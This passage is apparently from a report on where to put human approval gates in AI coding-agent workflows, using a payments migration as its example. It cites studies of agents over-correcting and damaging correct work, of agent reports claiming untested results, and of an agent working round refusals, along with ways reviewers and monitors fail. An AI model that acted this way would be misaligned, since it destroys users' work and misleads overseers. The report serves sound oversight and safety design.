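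$$T[i,j] = c_j + P_{ij}V_j + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q_{im}\left(\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} r_k + V_{m-1}\right)$$

Here $c_j$ is the time for the check, $d_k$ the time to inspect step $k$ during diagnosis, $f_m$ the time to explain the correction and $r_k$ the time to redo step $k$. $P_{ij}$ is the chance that all steps from $i+1$ to $j$ are right, and $Q_{im}$ the chance that the first mistake is at step $m$. $V_i$ is the expected time from step $i$ onwards with the best choice of next check:

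$$V_i = \min_{k>i} T[i,k]$$

In a job of $N$ steps, no steps remain after the final check, so $V_N = 0$. The program works backwards from there. It can leave out $f_m$ when comparing schedules, because the user eventually has to explain every correction under any of them.

The paper's example has five steps, with success probabilities of 0.7, 0.7, 0.9, 0.85 and 0.85. Checking, inspecting and redoing each take one unit of time per step. If the user has just confirmed step 3, should the next check come after step 4 or only at the end?

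The program first needs the expected time from step 4. There is one check to do, and a 15 per cent chance of having to inspect step 5, redo it and check again:

$$T[4,5] = 1 + 0.15\,(1 + 1 + T[4,5]) \quad\Rightarrow\quad T[4,5] \approx 1.53$$

Waiting until step 5 leaves two possible places for the first mistake. If it was at step 4, the user inspects one step and the agent redoes two. If it was at step 5, which has a probability of $0.85 \times 0.15 = 0.1275$, the user inspects two steps and the agent redoes one:

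$$T[3,5] = 1 + 0.15\,(1 + 2 + V_3) + 0.1275\,(2 + 1 + 1.53)$$

If waiting is the better choice, $V_3$ equals $T[3,5]$, and the equation gives 2.39. Checking after step 4 costs

$$T[3,4] = 1 + 0.85 \times 1.53 + 0.15\,(1 + 1 + 2.39) \approx 2.96$$

Waiting is therefore better. The check at step 4 takes one unit of time in every run, but it saves the agent from redoing one extra step only in the 15 per cent of runs where step 4 has gone wrong. If redoing a step took five times as long as a check, the same formula would narrowly favour checking after step 4.

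Zhou, Roy and colleagues tested the model with 48 people. Each supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. The average task took 229 seconds when people checked at the times the model chose, 13.54 per cent less than the 265 seconds it took when they checked only at the end. Each check also took 38 per cent less time on average, because people had fewer steps to review. Thirty-nine participants (81 per cent) preferred the intermediate checks.

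The time saved depended heavily on where the agent went wrong. It was about 29 per cent for early mistakes and 2 per cent for those in the middle, while tasks with late mistakes took 4.5 per cent longer. Every trial in this comparison contained a mistake, but at the error rates the researchers assumed, about a third of real runs would contain none, and the extra checks would only add time to those runs. The test with people compared the schedule only with a single check at the end, so it doesn't show that the schedule beats a simple rule such as checking every four steps.

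The model's most important limit is that it counts only time and assumes the agent can redo any step it gets wrong. In the payments job, it could help decide how often to check converted files. It can't place the gate for dropping the column, because the model puts each check after a step, and by then the data would be gone. Zhou, Roy and colleagues leave compulsory checks for high-stakes actions to future work. They also assume that the user always recognises a mistake, although people failed to identify one in 5 of the 40 trials in their preliminary study.

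### When the action can't be undone

For an irreversible action, the person has to decide before it happens. A gate is then worth having if

$$h \times q \times L > c$$

where $h$ is the chance that the action would do harm, $q$ the chance that the reviewer recognises the harm and stops it, $L$ the loss and $c$ the cost of the review. That cost should include delay and the occasional refusal of a harmless action.

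Suppose dropping the column has a 0.2 per cent chance of causing harm, and that harm would cost $200,000. Without a gate, the expected loss is $400. These figures are invented, as are the catch rates and review costs below.

| Chance that the reviewer catches the harm | Value of the gate | After a $15 review | After a $50 review |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 17% | $68 | +$53 | +$18 |
| 5% | $20 | +$5 | −$30 |

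A gate's value depends mostly on the reviewer's catch rate. At 17 per cent, even a review that takes half an hour of an engineer's time at $100 an hour is worth its cost, but at 5 per cent it is not. If hundreds of needless prompts have taught the reviewer to click "approve", and the catch rate falls from 17 to 5 per cent, the one necessary gate loses $48 of its value. That loss is on top of the cost of the time spent answering the needless prompts. Measured catch rates vary a great deal with what the reviewer sees, so a team should not assume a high one.

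*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives the same rule for deciding whether a person should check data that a program has read from a document. Its version compares the chance of an error before review with the chance after it, which makes it easier to allow for reviewers who introduce errors. If an approver sometimes changes the right database name to the wrong one, the gate may do more harm than good.

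The four criteria fit into the rule. Reversibility and the extent of damage determine $L$, and uncertainty raises $h$. New authority is harder to estimate, because a new credential may do no harm itself but increases the possible loss from every later step. High risk alone also doesn't justify a review. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that review should go first to cases where the reviewer can still change the outcome. Showing an engineer a suspicious database command helps little if the engineer can't tell from the request whether the command is safe.

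In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, independent researcher Turan (2026) treats human attention as a limited budget that each approval request draws on. In this model, more requests help at first, but beyond some point they make oversight worse. An attacker can exploit this by flooding the reviewer with harmless requests before sending the harmful one. Turan says that both results come from a model and need to be tested in a study with people.

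For small, frequent actions, a team may want to review only a share. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates how large this share should be when unreviewed errors can lead to others. If $a$ is the share of actions that nobody reviews, $c$ the cost of a review and $H$ the expected harm from one unreviewed action, the average cost per action is

$$(1-a)\,c + a\,H\,(1 + \beta a)$$

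where $\beta$ measures how strongly errors spread. When $H$ is less than $c$, the cost is lowest at

$$a^* = \frac{c - H}{2\beta H}$$

or at 1 if this comes to more than 1. Suppose reviewing a converted file costs $5, an unreviewed one causes $1.50 of expected harm and $\beta$ is 1.5. The team should then leave 78 per cent of the files unreviewed and look at about 89 of the 400. Without any spread of errors, it would be cheapest to review none. The formula assumes that reviewers catch everything and that all files are alike. A team can improve on it by choosing the 89 files with the most complicated payment code.

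### A test of a gate on irreversible actions

In September 2026, Mao, Qian and colleagues tested such a gate in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It*. Their benchmark has 365 tasks in which an agent's work is already correct, but the agent is then falsely told that the work has caused a problem. The agent can't reach the evidence that would settle the matter, so it should leave the work alone and ask for more information.

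In one task, an infrastructure manager blames an approved security certificate for a website fault. The certificate has no replacement, so removing it would shut down secure connections. GPT-5.6-Sol acknowledged this in its output but removed the certificate anyway. Across 14 models in Claude Code, agents damaged correct work in 12.5 to 60 per cent of runs. The researchers call this over-correction.

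They then tried three remedies with GPT-5.6-Sol and MiniMax-M3, each in four different harnesses:

| Remedy | Runs with damage to correct work |
|---|---:|
| None | 41.9% |
| A written rule that the agent must find new evidence before undoing finished work | 13.2% |
| A gate that holds back irreversible actions until the agent cites such evidence or a user confirms again | 11.9% |
| The same gate, active only when the transcript shows signs of a false confession or ignored evidence | 10.8% |

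The gate on irreversible actions reduced over-correction by about 72 per cent. Either a person or an agent that cited evidence could open it. The results don't separate these two routes, so they don't show how much people contributed to the reduction.

The written rule did almost as well as the gate, but in short tests with the instruction still in the context window. Compaction often removes instructions of this type, so a gate in the harness is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the model's memory. A more serious gap in the evidence is that every accusation in the benchmark was false, so a gate that refused every change would have scored perfectly. Nobody has measured how often these gates would block a necessary correction.

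### The case for many approvals and the case for few

People who want frequent approval argue that a mistake is easiest to correct before other work depends on it. Seven of the eight people in Zhou, Roy and colleagues' preliminary study disliked checking only at the end. One complained of the time lost while an agent kept working on a misunderstanding that a single question would have cleared up. A participant in the larger test compared the agent to a new employee, whose manager would check intermediate work until the employee had done the job properly several times. On this view, an agent has to earn autonomy, and earning it should take longer for more important tasks.

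People who favour few gates reply that constant checking removes the reason for using an agent. One person in the preliminary study said of approving every step, "I'd rather do it myself." *Agent-Native Applications* adds that frequent or hurried requests make reviews worse. IMDA recommends human approval for sensitive actions but considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale. Those who favour few gates consider a long list of approvals falsely reassuring, because it shows a human decision at every step although nobody really made one.

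The strongest measured evidence for frequent checks comes from agents that got each step right about 90 per cent of the time. An agent that gets each step right 99.9 per cent of the time completes a 16-step run successfully in 98 per cent of cases, so checks along the way would rarely help. For ordinary, reversible work, the argument for few gates therefore gets stronger as agents improve.

A good track record is a much weaker reason to remove a gate when the action is irreversible. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes widening an agent's powers only where there is evidence that people can detect failures, recover from them and stay in control. A track record can't provide much of that evidence for rare actions. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.2 per cent of an agent's database column drops are harmful, a team would need about 1,500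 drops without an accident. Most teams will never have that many, so they should keep the gate even if the agent has made no mistake in its first twenty attempts.

### Gates for steps that nobody has written yet

A developer can put a gate before step 7 of a fixed workflow because everyone knows what that step does. When a model generates the workflow, step 7 doesn't exist until the model writes it, and it may be different in the next run. The gate therefore has to attach to something that stays the same across runs, and there are three main candidates.

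One place for a human gate is the generated plan. The system pauses after generating the script so a person can read it before it runs. The approval should cover that exact script and lapse if the model changes it, since otherwise the system may run a plan that nobody approved. A plan gate can't control the commands that subagents choose inside their own loops.

A gate can also be tied to an effect, such as changing a live database or sending a message outside the company. It then applies whether a developer, a script or a subagent asked for the action. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Codex comes close to this. It approves actions inside its sandbox, a closed environment with limited access, and asks a person only when an action would cross the boundary. A subagent can therefore edit and test files in the sandbox without asking, but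 must ask before reaching an outside server.

Some effects depend on earlier steps in the run, as with the invoice file. To catch these, Hossain and colleagues record where each file comes from. If an agent builds a new file from the raw invoices, their system marks it as containing invoice data, whatever its name. Before the agent sends the file, the system checks this record against the user's instructions and classifies the action as allowed, forbidden or unknown. In a test with one agent, automatically blocking the forbidden and unknown cases reduced the share of runs with a harmful effect from 43.3 to 5.0 per cent. A human approver can also use the record to see what a harmless-looking request would do in combination with earlier steps. The approach works only for tools whose actions the system can observe.

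The third candidate for a gate is the credential. If the agent has no password for the live database, no plan it writes can drop the column, and the request for the password becomes the gate. *Guarded Commits* (2026) applies this idea to merging code. Only a small, separate program has the credential for merging, and it accepts a change only with a valid approval. If the agent had the credential, it could call the merge function directly and bypass the reviewer. Credential gates are simple and hard to get around, but coarse. A password that lets an agent drop one column may let it drop every other column, so the approval should cover a single command and then expire.

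Gates on plans, effects and credentials complement each other. A person reads the plan to judge whether the job makes sense, and the other two gates catch anything missing from the plan. Enforcing the gates is a separate engineering problem.

### Placing the gates for the 400 files

The payments team can manage with five human decisions, plus a few alarms. The times are assumptions for one engineer.

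| Point in the job | What the approver sees | Time |
|---|---|---:|
| Before the first ten files | The script, the list of files and the agents' permissions | 15 min |
| Before the other 390 files | The ten converted files, their test results and the measured cost | 30 min |
| Before the merge | Full test results, every changed test, unresolved files and a sample of the conversions | 90 min |
| Before the deployment | The stages of the release and the conditions for reversing it | 15 min |
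| Before dropping the column | The database's name, recent use of the column and proof that a backup works | 20 min |

Together these take less than three hours, compared with almost 17 for approving every tool call.

The first gate is on the plan. The approver checks that the script covers all 400 files, tells every subagent to stay away from the database, and gives none of them the password. The second gate comes early because Zhou, Roy and colleagues found the largest savings for early mistakes, and because a misunderstanding about refunds would show up here before it could spread. As in the pilot, the ten files should include some of the largest.

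The agents convert the remaining files without a routine gate. They work in separate copies that the team can restore, so the expected loss from any single edit is small. If a subagent looks for credentials, contacts an unfamiliar address or fails repeatedly, the harness should pause it and call an engineer. Review of a changed test can wait until the merge, as long as other agents can't see the change and copy it. A later script for the 30 unusual files needs its own approval.

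Before the merge, the approver can read all the changed tests, which should be few, and a sample of the conversions that favours code for refunds and currencies. Nobody should claim to have read everything. If the approver finds more than one or two real faults in the sample, the batch should go back. Merging in eight batches of 50 files would take more time in total but make each decision easier. The approval must apply to the exact version that the approver saw. *Guarded Commits* notes that products such as GitHub tie an approval to the code change but not to the evidence behind it, so the team should save the test results with the approval.

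For the deployment, *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), a survey of agents that run networks and computer systems, recommends giving the reviewer a package instead of a chat transcript. The package contains the proposed change, the conditions that must hold beforehand, the checks, a gradual release plan, the triggers for reversing the release and links to the evidence. The payments team might first send 1 per cent of payments through the new code. One person would approve the start, and an automated check would reverse the release if failed payments exceeded a set level.

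The last gate should come days or weeks after the deployment. While the column exists, the team can return to the old code, so dropping it makes the deployment much harder to reverse. The approver needs to know that no program has read the column for some time, including monthly jobs that a search of the 400 files would not reveal.

Making the action reversible is better still. The team can rename the column first and wait to see what breaks, then restore a backup on a test machine to confirm that the backup works. Suppose this lowers the possible loss from $200,000 to $5,000. With the same 0.2 per cent chance of harm, the expected loss falls from $400 to $10, a saving of $390. Without the backup, a reviewer with a catch rate of 17 per cent would have saved $68. The approver's main task at this gate is therefore to check that the backup is complete and recent, because the possible loss returns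 to $200,000 if it isn't.

If no approver is available, the command should not run. IMDA recommends refusing actions by default when a human supervisor is unreachable. Blocking some actions would cause serious problems, but keeping an unused column for another week would cause almost none.

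## What human reviewers catch and what helps them

The gate before the column drop does little good if the approver can't tell a bad request from a good one. In studies from 2026, reviewers stopped between a seventh and three quarters of the requests they should have refused. The studies differed in what reviewers saw, how many requests they handled and how many of those were bad, and a team can control at least the first two.

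### How people supervise agents

People give an agent more freedom as they get used to it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined Claude Code at a time when the product still asked for approval of each action by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and those with around 750 did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for beginners. (A turn lasts from the moment Claude starts work until it finishes, asks something or the user stops it.)

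Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each action in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the tool more from the start. An interruption also doesn't always mean the user caught a mistake. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17 per cent Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

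Most turns are too short for much to go wrong unseen, with a median of about 45 seconds. But between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. Claude stopped on its own to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In 35 per cent of its stops it offered a choice of approaches, and in 11 per cent it asked for approval. These questions are useful, but Claude asks them only when it recognises that it needs help.

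In a separate sample of almost a million tool calls by customers' agents, only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible. At that rate, 4,000 calls would include 32 irreversible ones, few enough for a person to examine properly. However, Claude classified each call on its own, and the sample contains a lot of routine file editing. An independent study, *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026), searched 355,942 actions from real coding sessions for commands such as recursive deletions and found them in 0.3 per cent.

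Supervision also starts before the approval prompt and continues after it. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own employer, Microsoft. The developers set limits before a run, planned the work with the agent and reviewed the result afterwards. They rarely watched the agent while it worked, partly because they gave it small tasks that it finished quickly. That reason doesn't apply to a four-hour migration, but probably nobody would watch all of it either.

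### What rejection rates leave open

By August 2026, Claude Code users were rejecting 3 per cent of permission prompts and 39 per cent of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). It is tempting to conclude that people review plans well and commands badly. But the rejection rate $r$ combines three quantities:

$$r = hq + (1-h)f$$

Here $h$ is the share of proposals that are faulty, $q$ the share of faulty ones that the reviewer rejects and $f$ the share of sound ones that the reviewer rejects. Very different reviewers can produce the same $r$, as these invented figures show:

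| Gate | Faulty proposals ($h$) | Faulty ones rejected ($q$) | Sound ones rejected ($f$) | All rejections ($r$) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Command | 2% | 90% | 1.2% | 3% |
| Command | 2% | 10% | 2.9% | 3% |
| Plan | 20% | 90% | 26% | 39% |
| Plan | 20% | 10% | 46% | 39% |

A user may reject a safe plan because another approach seems more elegant. But most commands are harmless, so even an excellent reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Plan review and command review also catch different faults, since a plan doesn't yet contain a command with the wrong database name, for example. To measure $q$, a researcher has to plant requests known to be bad and count the refusals.

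### One dangerous command among many prompts

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to work on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and approving it had no effect.

The testers refused the command in 13.6 per cent of cases. Claude Code's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The published counts are enough to reconstruct how the two overlapped:

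| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the check missed. Requiring approval from both the testers and the check would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 per cent, compared with 89.0 per cent for the check alone.

Detection also fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop examining new ones. But Anthropic doesn't report whether it randomized the position of the dangerous command. If it didn't, the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been those who clicked fastest all along.

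The study's design limits what the result means for a team with its own systems. The testers had no code or customers of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing they were being evaluated may have had the opposite effect. Each tester saw only one dangerous command. The comparison gives no false alarm rate for the testers or the automated check, so a check that blocked far too many safe commands would look just as good. Anthropic published the study in the announcement that made the automated check the default, so it had a commercial interest in the outcome.

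Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the automated check. But users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

Other evidence also suggests that people often don't read prompts. In the university study *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission requests. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to make them go away.

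This habit also removes the gate for later requests. Anthropic found that half of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, often one broad enough to permit any Python program. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned prompts off, and in 31, the prompt gave too little information to judge the command's effect. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but the script can contain any code.

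### Fewer prompts are not enough

If fatigue were the only problem, people who got fewer prompts should judge each one better. Yan (2026) tested something close to this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered, self-funded study. The 113 participants, none of them software professionals, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages, went beyond the assigned tasks.

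| How the group gave permission | Prompts per person | Out-of-scope actions blocked |
|---|---:|---:|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% |
| A model approved some actions and passed on the rest | 10.0 | 54% |
| Wrote rules in advance: allow, ask or never | 10.9 | 40% |

The people who wrote rules did worst. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They then approved 67 per cent of the out-of-scope actions they were asked about, compared with 40 per cent in the group that reviewed every action individually. Perhaps choosing "ask" made them feel they had already made the important decision, but Yan's experiment can't show this.

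Some of the approvals were hardly mistakes. For example, most people in every group let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, a call nobody had requested but few would mind. Yan also added participants to the rules group later without random assignment. Eighteen actions are probably too few for fatigue to develop, so the study doesn't contradict the decline that Anthropic measured. It does show that cutting prompts from 18 to about 11 doesn't by itself make people more careful. The payments team has reduced 4,000 approvals to five, but it still has to decide what each approver will see.

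### When permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

Some requests would fool even a rested and attentive reviewer. Hossain and colleagues distinguish local violations, which are visible in the proposed action and its arguments, from cumulative ones, which a reviewer can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. They call the second kind a cumulative authorization failure. Their invoice example involved an attacker, but ordinary work can produce one too:

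1. The payments team renames the old column to see what breaks. A monthly refund report stops working.
2. Someone asks an agent to clear up failing jobs. The agent switches the report off, which it has permission to do.
3. For the next 35 days, no program tries to read the column.
4. An agent asks to drop the column and correctly states that nothing has used it for 35 days.

Each step is within the rules, and the final request contains no false statement. But the column looks unused only because an agent disabled the program that used it. An approver who sees the command, the right database name and "35 days without use" has good reason to approve the request.

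A person who sees only the latest request is missing the information in the run's history. When Hossain and colleagues removed that history from their automatic monitor, it detected 16 of 80 cumulative violations instead of 69.

They then tested how much the information helps people. Eighty unpaid volunteers, 20 per version of the approval screen, each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
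|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The user's original rule and a log in time order as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, arranged around the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

Most of the improvement came from adding facts, and the value of arranging them is less certain. After adjustment, the rate of harmful approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the last version than with the log, but the 95 per cent interval runs from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. When a violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers did equally badly with the last two versions, approving 7 of 30 harmful requests with each.

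The better screens take longer to read. At 33 seconds each, 4,000 approvals would take 37 hours, while for five gates the extra time is negligible. These screens also lead people to refuse more harmless requests. If one request in a hundred were harmful, a reviewer with the error rates in the last row would refuse about 20 harmless requests for every harmful one caught, and would probably soon start approving requests more readily.

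This may be part of the reason why the three experiments produced such different catch rates:

| Study | Requests that should have been refused | Caught with individual approval |
|---|---|---:|
| Yan | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, simplest screen | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Anthropic | 1 in a whole session | 14% |

People who see a bad request every minute or two have a reason to keep looking. The studies differ in too many other ways to prove that the rarity of bad requests caused the gap, but real work is closer to the last row of the table. A team probably won't match the 76 per cent that Hossain and colleagues' best screen achieved in a short test with many bad requests.

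### Why a convincing account can mislead

Reviewers seldom read the full record of a run, and rely on substitutes. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four among the developers they studied: treating the plan as an account of what the agent did, treating passed tests as proof of correct code, skimming for anything odd, and trusting the agent in areas they didn't know well. These save a great deal of time, and some are reasonable for a prototype, but each has a weakness that matters at an important gate.

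An agent's plan is an unreliable guide to what it did. In the sessions where Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare a stated plan with the log, agents had dropped an average of 28 per cent of the planned steps. The agent's closing report is unreliable too. Across 5,115 sessions, these reports mentioned about one action in eleven. A summary has to omit most actions, but the reports were also skewed. The further an agent had departed from its plan, the more the steps in its report resembled the plan instead of the work. Some reports also claimed results that no action in the log could have established, such as "All tests pass" in a session where no tests had run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich don't estimate how common false claims are, because the model they used to judge them agreed poorly with a human reader.

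In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that passed the available checks. Participants readily spotted the visible failures but often missed the silent defects while feeling confident, because they ran general checks that couldn't reveal the fault or misread evidence that did. A reviewer therefore needs the result of a check that would have come out differently if the request were wrong.

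A clearer presentation may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tried to build one for an agent that looks things up on the web. One task in their first study was to compare annual passes with day tickets at an aquarium. When the agent couldn't find the price for a child, it usually estimated it, and only half of the participants who were given an estimate noticed.

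The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, then compared three ways of summarising a run. Participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps and 65 per cent when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, although the tasks differed between the versions. People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

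In the final study, 12 people each used the ordinary record of the run for some tasks and an improved version, which linked requirements and assumptions to the evidence, for others. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 73 to 77 per cent with the improved version. People who correctly identified a wrong answer did so in 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they mistook a wrong answer for a right one, their average confidence was higher with the improved version, at 4.8 on a seven-point scale instead of 3.6. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks beside the requirements contributed to this false confidence. The figures are rough because there were so few participants, but they are a reason not to judge an approval screen by how confident its users feel.

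### An approval screen for the column drop

Most approval prompts in current products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. Richer displays usually accompany file edits and plans, which are often easier to reverse than a command. For the column, the payments team could use a screen like this, with invented details:

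```
THE TEAM'S RULE
"Drop the column only when no program has needed it for 35 days."

EXACT ACTION
ALTER TABLE payments DROP COLUMN old_token_retired;
Database: payments-live (customers use this one)

COMBINED EFFECT
Deletes 2,140,000 values. The old payment code cannot run afterwards.
One program that used the column is off because of this migration.

EVIDENCE
Last successful read: 36 days ago, by refund-report       [log]
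Agent 212 switched refund-report off 35 days ago          [change]
Test restore from backup: yesterday, all rows present     [result]

NOT KNOWN
The query log does not cover the yearly audit export.

HOW TO UNDO IT
Restore from backup, about 3 hours.

[Run this command once]   [Refuse this command]
[Refuse any removal of this column]   [Ask for more evidence]
```

The rule, the exact action, the combined effect and the links follow the four design principles that Hossain and colleagues derived. Quoting the rule word for word means the approver doesn't need to remember it. The harness should fill in the action and the evidence from its own records, because an agent's description may repeat the agent's mistake. The statement of the combined effect draws the approver's attention to the disabled report, and the links let the approver check the statement. A wrong statement could do more harm than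 none, because people would rely on it.

The section on what is not known comes from the aquarium problem. If nobody has checked the yearly export, the screen should leave a visible gap instead of a tick. In this example, the approver should refuse for now and ask whether anyone still needs the refund report and whether the export reads the column.

Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be undone and how. They also note that "deny" is ambiguous. After one of their interviewees refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued in another way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. The screen therefore separates refusing one command from refusing every route to the same result. It has no "always allow" button. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or a deadline, so a system shouldn't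 treat them as a lasting preference.

The merge needs a different screen because the approver has to judge hundreds of edits. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the related changes together. The team could group the conversions by type, so that the approver sees all the refund code at once and can spot an unusual edit more easily.

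The same paper treats the quality of oversight as something to measure. The team can measure it by planting faults in rehearsal requests, such as a backup from the wrong database or a disabled report. If approvers catch 17 of 20 faults, the measured rate is 85 per cent, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 62 to 97 per cent. Even a rehearsal this small would expose a screen on which nobody notices the disabled report. The team should also include requests without faults, or it may reward people for refusing everything.

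### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Effective human oversight is also a legal requirement for high-risk AI systems in the European Union, under Article 14 of the AI Act, adopted in 2024. One main group of high-risk systems is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices. The other is AI for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including recruitment, credit scoring, education and law enforcement. A system in the second group can be exempt if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task, but not if it profiles people.

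Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
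- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or stop the system safely.

A separate article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Most of this concerns the ability to understand and interrupt a system, so Article 14 doesn't require a human gate at every action. It does require one for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. At least two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The duty to guard against overreliance matters for every approval screen, because a person who approves requests by reflex provides little effective oversight.

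The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2027 for regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Providers should check the consolidated text before relying on either timetable.

An agent that converts payment code probably belongs to neither high-risk group. If the same company used an agent to rank job applicants or assess customers' creditworthiness, Article 14 would normally apply.

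## Enforcing the gates and automating routine approvals

A gate is binding only if the agent cannot take the action without approval, whatever the model outputs. Otherwise, the agent could still drop the column after a reviewer refused. The payments team needs binding gates for the merge, the deployment and the database command. An automated check can decide on the thousands of smaller actions in between.

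### From written rules to withheld credentials

Many teams write their security rules in a file that the model reads at the start of a session, such as `CLAUDE.md` in Claude Code. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* argues that this is no better than asking the agent to promise to behave. The harness can enforce some rules itself, but *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) found that few security rules in these files match a control built into the product. An automatic count put the share at 16.6 per cent, and a comparison with human labels suggested that this was too high. For example, permission rules can't enforce "Never commit secrets" because they don't inspect what a file contains.

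Claude Code has two kinds of binding rule. A deny rule blocks an action in every permission mode, and an ask rule requires a person's approval even in auto mode. Anthropic warns that ask rules for commands match the command's text, so a different command that does the same thing may not trigger the prompt. Instructions in the conversation are weaker than either rule. If a user writes "wait until I review before deploying", auto mode's classifier blocks deployments, but it rereads the instruction from the transcript each time. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the boundary can be lost if compaction removes that message, and a team that needs a guarantee should add a deny rule.

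Withholding the merge credential from the agent is more dependable than matching commands. *Guarded Commits* notes that coding agents can typically access the user's credentials when they run shell commands, even when a sandbox limits their access to files and the network. A separate program should hold the merge credential. That program can either issue a short-lived token for one approved merge or be the only program with network access to the merge function.

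### The merge as a guarded commit

*Guarded Commits* calls this separate program an adapter. In the payments job, the merge would work like this:

1. A transaction manager fixes the version of the approval policy that applies to this merge. It also fixes which earlier decisions count, using a ledger to which programs can add records but which they can't rewrite.
2. The system assembles the evidence: the changes to the 400 files, the test results, every changed test and the list of unresolved files.
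3. An engineer approves, edits or rejects the merge. The ledger records the decision with a hash of the code and of the evidence. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the content.
4. The adapter compares the record with the merge request and uses its credential only if four conditions hold.

| Condition | What it means for the payments merge |
|---|---|
| The run passed the required gate | An approval from another branch of the workflow doesn't count |
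| The policy and ledger match | The engineer decided under the policy version fixed at the start |
| The code matches | The code about to merge has the same hash as the approved code |
| The source of the decision is valid | A reused or automatic decision meets the policy's conditions for using one |

If an agent corrects a typo in one file ten minutes after the approval, the hash changes, the adapter refuses the merge, and the merge goes back for review. Another review is a nuisance for a typo, but the hash doesn't show whether an edit fixed a typo or altered a refund rule. If the engineer makes the correction during the review, the record covers both the old and new versions, and the adapter merges the new one.

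The merge can still fail after approval, for example if the code-hosting service is down. The adapter then retries with an identifier derived from the approval record, so the service can recognise a repeated request if it supports such identifiers. If a merge goes through without a record, the workflow blocks further actions on the same target or requests a new review.

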